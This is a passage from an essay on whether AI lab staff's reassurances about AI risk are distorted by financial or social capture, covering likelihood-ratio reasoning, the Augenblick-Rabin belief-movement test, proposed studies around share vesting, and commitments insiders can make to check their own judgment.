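Capture can also affect a whole company at once. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone at a lab is captured, and otherwise nobody is. If five employees all say that the risk is manageable, the likelihood ratio in favour of that claim is only 1.32, slightly lower than for one employee alone, because five uncaptured people would often disagree with each other. If four say it is manageable and one raises an alarm, the ratio rises to about 14, because the dissent shows that the lab isn't captured and that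 the other four opinions are therefore useful evidence.

That figure is much too high for a real lab, because it treats colleagues' judgments as independent when they share data and talk all day. A lab could also tolerate a single pessimist for show. Still, open disagreement among a lab's staff should make an outsider trust their reassurances more.

On the same numbers, differing views about the risk explain why people disagree so much about who is captured. If half of insiders are captured and an insider says that the risk is manageable, a campaigner who is certain that it isn't should put the chance that the speaker is captured at 77 per cent. A defender of the lab who is certain that it is manageable should put it at 56 per cent. Both have done the sums correctly, but the campaigner can't then cite the speaker's capture as new evidence that the risk is unmanageable, because he assumed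 that when he calculated the chance of capture.

### When alarm loses its weight

Warnings keep their value in this example because the speaker has nothing to gain by giving them. American courts apply a similar idea to second-hand statements. They usually exclude them, but if the original speaker can't testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

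Someone who has left a lab may no longer be speaking against her interests. She might want a job with a campaign group, a book contract or a large audience, which are all easier to get with an alarming story. Suppose half of those who leave would raise an alarm whatever they had seen. The ratio for their warnings is then 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71, and an outsider who began at 50 per cent should drop to 41 per cent instead of 22. Jacob Coxon's warning deserves more weight than that, because he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. But his posts reached an enormous audience, and others who leave might hope for the same attention.

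Current staff can also raise alarms at little risk to themselves, such as warnings about rival labs or about AI in general. Outsiders should give most weight to statements that could harm the speaker's interests, such as a request that her own company delay its next model.

The same reasoning applies to the labs' critics. If a campaigner whose donors expect bad news says that a particular launch was safe, his statement keeps its full weight as evidence, no matter how many of his colleagues call every launch unsafe.

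### A test that doesn't need the evidence

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that outsiders can use because it needs only a person's forecasts, not the information behind them. It relies on the fact that a rational person can't predict which way she will change her mind. If a new employee puts some risk at 40 per cent but expects the lab's evidence to lower her estimate to 20, her estimate should already be 20.

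Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty in a forecast as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a person gives to something happening. Uncertainty is 0.25 when the forecast is 50 per cent and zero when the person is sure either way. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

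If a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational person's next forecast equals her current one on average, so *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Suppose an employee forecasts each month whether her lab will delay its next model, and in the end it doesn't.

| Month | Forecast of a delay | Squared change | Uncertainty |
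|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | | 0.21 |
| February | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| March | 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| April | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| May | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| June (no delay) | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |

Her movement totals 0.51, while her uncertainty fell by 0.21. She seems to have overreacted to the news, but one series is weak evidence. By the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a rational person who started at 30 per cent could move at least this much up to 41 per cent of the time. Even with their tighter bound, her movement would have to exceed about 2.5 to count as irrational at the usual 5 per cent level.

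Researchers would therefore have to combine many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest applying their main test only when total movement is at least 3. If researchers followed each forecast until the answer was known, that would take about 15 questions with forecasts starting at 30 per cent, or 64 with forecasts starting at 5 per cent. Not all the questions need to have been settled, so researchers could include forecasts about dangers that may be decades away.

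Ordinary forecasters don't pass the test either. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20 per cent more than they should have. Those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. So a lab's staff would have to do worse on the test than similar people outside before anyone blamed the lab.

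The test is bad at detecting the pattern that most worries critics of the labs. Suppose an employee's estimate of some risk falls from 40 per cent to 10, five points at a time. Her uncertainty falls by 0.15, ten times her movement of 0.015, so she has become much more confident without seeming to learn anything major. But that can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will lose if he makes a single gaffe, so each day without one slightly improves his chances. Each quiet month at a lab might be similar good news. They show that, for this reason, no single series of estimates can prove that someone moved too little.

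A slide that crosses 50 per cent is even harder to detect. If an estimate falls from 80 per cent to 20 in ten-point steps, uncertainty is 0.16 at both ends and movement is only 0.06, so a large change of view produces a small discrepancy. A change that starts at exactly 50 per cent produces no discrepancy on average, whatever its cause. The test also can't detect that an employee never reads the incident reports, because her forecasts look like those of a rational person who didn't have them. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, is also hard to detect, because it reduced movement by no more than about 13 per cent in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations.

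A simpler test would be better at finding capture. Researchers could average the changes in staff's estimates over many questions and check whether the result differs from zero in the direction that suits the company. Augenblick and Rabin also mention a variant of their test that should work better for motivated beliefs if researchers know what the person would like to believe, as they often would at a lab. However, with either test, researchers can mistake the effect of shared news for bias. If models turn out to be better behaved than people feared, everyone's estimates will fall, inside the labs and outside.

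### Studies that could separate the two

The most useful records are forecasts that people made before they joined an AI company. Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated in 2021 that there was about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and raised this to more than 10 per cent the following year. He joined Anthropic in 2025, so readers could compare any new estimate with two that he made while working elsewhere. But one person's estimates aren't enough to separate the effect of the job from the effect of everything else that happened in those years.

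A proper study would compare people who accepted jobs at labs with similar people who had offers and declined. Suppose both groups initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent on average, and two years later the joiners put it at 25 and the decliners at 35. News that everyone saw would explain the five-point drop in both groups. The joiners' further ten-point drop would come from working at a lab, but it could reflect either inside information or capture. The comparison would also be misleading if the joiners were already becoming less worried before they accepted.

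Vesting dates could help distinguish changes of mind caused by new information from those caused by capture, because companies set the dates years ahead, regardless of when evidence about AI will appear. If an employee's views shifted just after a large block of her shares vested, inside information would be a poor explanation. But vesting dates are an imperfect test, because many shares vest gradually, employees know the dates in advance, and an employee who keeps her vested shares has the same stake in the company as before.

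The end of Anthropic's restrictions on share sales would be a better date to study. Most existing holders will be free to sell by about mid-May 2027, so researchers could question staff early that year and again in the summer and winter. They should compare everyone who becomes free to sell with recent recruits who own little stock. Comparing sellers with non-sellers could mislead, because the most worried employees might sell first.

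Another comparison is between people hired just before and just after 17 May 2024, when the company's charity match became less generous for new staff. The two groups probably had similar evidence and reasons for joining, but a rise in the share price is worth much more to the earlier group's charities. Few people join in any one month, so this comparison would reveal only a large effect.

Researchers could also check whether people's views move in both directions or only in the direction that suits their employer. The survey should include some risks that don't affect the company, to see whether views on those change in the same way. Even a one-sided shift wouldn't prove capture, because the evidence may happen to favour the company on every question that matters to it.

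The most direct test is to show outsiders the same evidence, as Congress found when Ray Kidder and Livermore's managers interpreted the same classified records. If several qualified outsiders start out worried, read what the insider read and end up agreeing with her, her change of mind was probably justified. If they disagree, they may have missed something she learned from years of daily work. The company shouldn't choose the outsiders, and they shouldn't need its goodwill afterwards.

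Researchers could test whether staff are more forgiving of their own employer without needing confidential evidence. They could send a realistic report of a fictional accident to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, naming the reader's employer in half of the copies and a rival in the other half. If people judged the accident less serious when it happened at their own company, the evidence couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have read the same account. About 200 participants would be enough to detect a moderate bias, and recruiting that many seems possible, since hundreds of lab employees signed the July letter on pacing AI. Testing new hires before their first day and again later would show whether any favouritism grew after they joined.

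Internal messages are another source of evidence, and are sometimes very revealing. After the financial crisis, the SEC lawyer James Kidney wanted the agency to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs over a mortgage deal, but colleagues opposed him. In an email, the head of the team described typical defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak later took this as evidence that the lawyers sympathized with people they saw as their own kind. He also allowed that the SEC might not have won the wider case, so the lawyers may also have had a good reason to oppose Kidney. Emails like these usually become public only after a lawsuit or a leak, so the available ones are an unrepresentative sample.

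Most of the data for these studies doesn't seem to be public. There are old blog posts, a few numerical estimates, resignation letters and lists of signatories, but apparently no series in which the same safety staff answer the same questions before, during and after a job at a lab. The survey around May 2027 could start such a series. It should include staff at several labs, evaluators and government institutes, as well as people who turned down lab jobs. A university should hold the answers so that no employer can see them. The companies would have to let their staff take part, but they wouldn't have to release anything secret.

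### What an insider can do alone

An insider can't wait for a study before deciding whether to trust herself. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, points out that we often have to judge our own thinking, although no court would let us judge our own case. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that when a suspicious influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, it can still give a person reason to do something about the worry. Most safety staff are probably subject to influences of this kind.

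The simplest method is to keep dated forecasts. Before starting the job, a researcher could write down her estimates of the main risks, how far she trusts each lab's leaders, and what evidence would change her mind. If she is less worried a year later, she can check whether she saw the evidence she had listed or merely got used to the place. Her old estimates may have been wrong, so a change in them isn't a sign of capture by itself. Without a written record, though, she might not remember that she once thought differently.

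She could also write down what would make her leave, such as "I will resign within three months if the company releases a model after its safety team has advised against it in writing". A vaguer condition like "if the company stops caring about safety" wouldn't help, because she would have to judge whether it had, and by then her judgment might have changed. But even with the specific condition, the safety team might have been wrong, and a promise made before she knew how the company worked could force her out of a job in which she was doing good.

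To keep some flexibility, she can name a person who may release her from the promise, ideally someone who understands the field but has no shares in the company and few friends there. She should also save enough to live on for six months or a year, outside company stock, so that she can afford to keep the promise. If she wants to change the condition, she should do it while nothing is at stake, and keep the old version with a note of her reasons. If she has loosened it three times, each time shortly before it would have applied, that pattern is independent evidence about her own judgment, which Vavova's principle requires her to take seriously.
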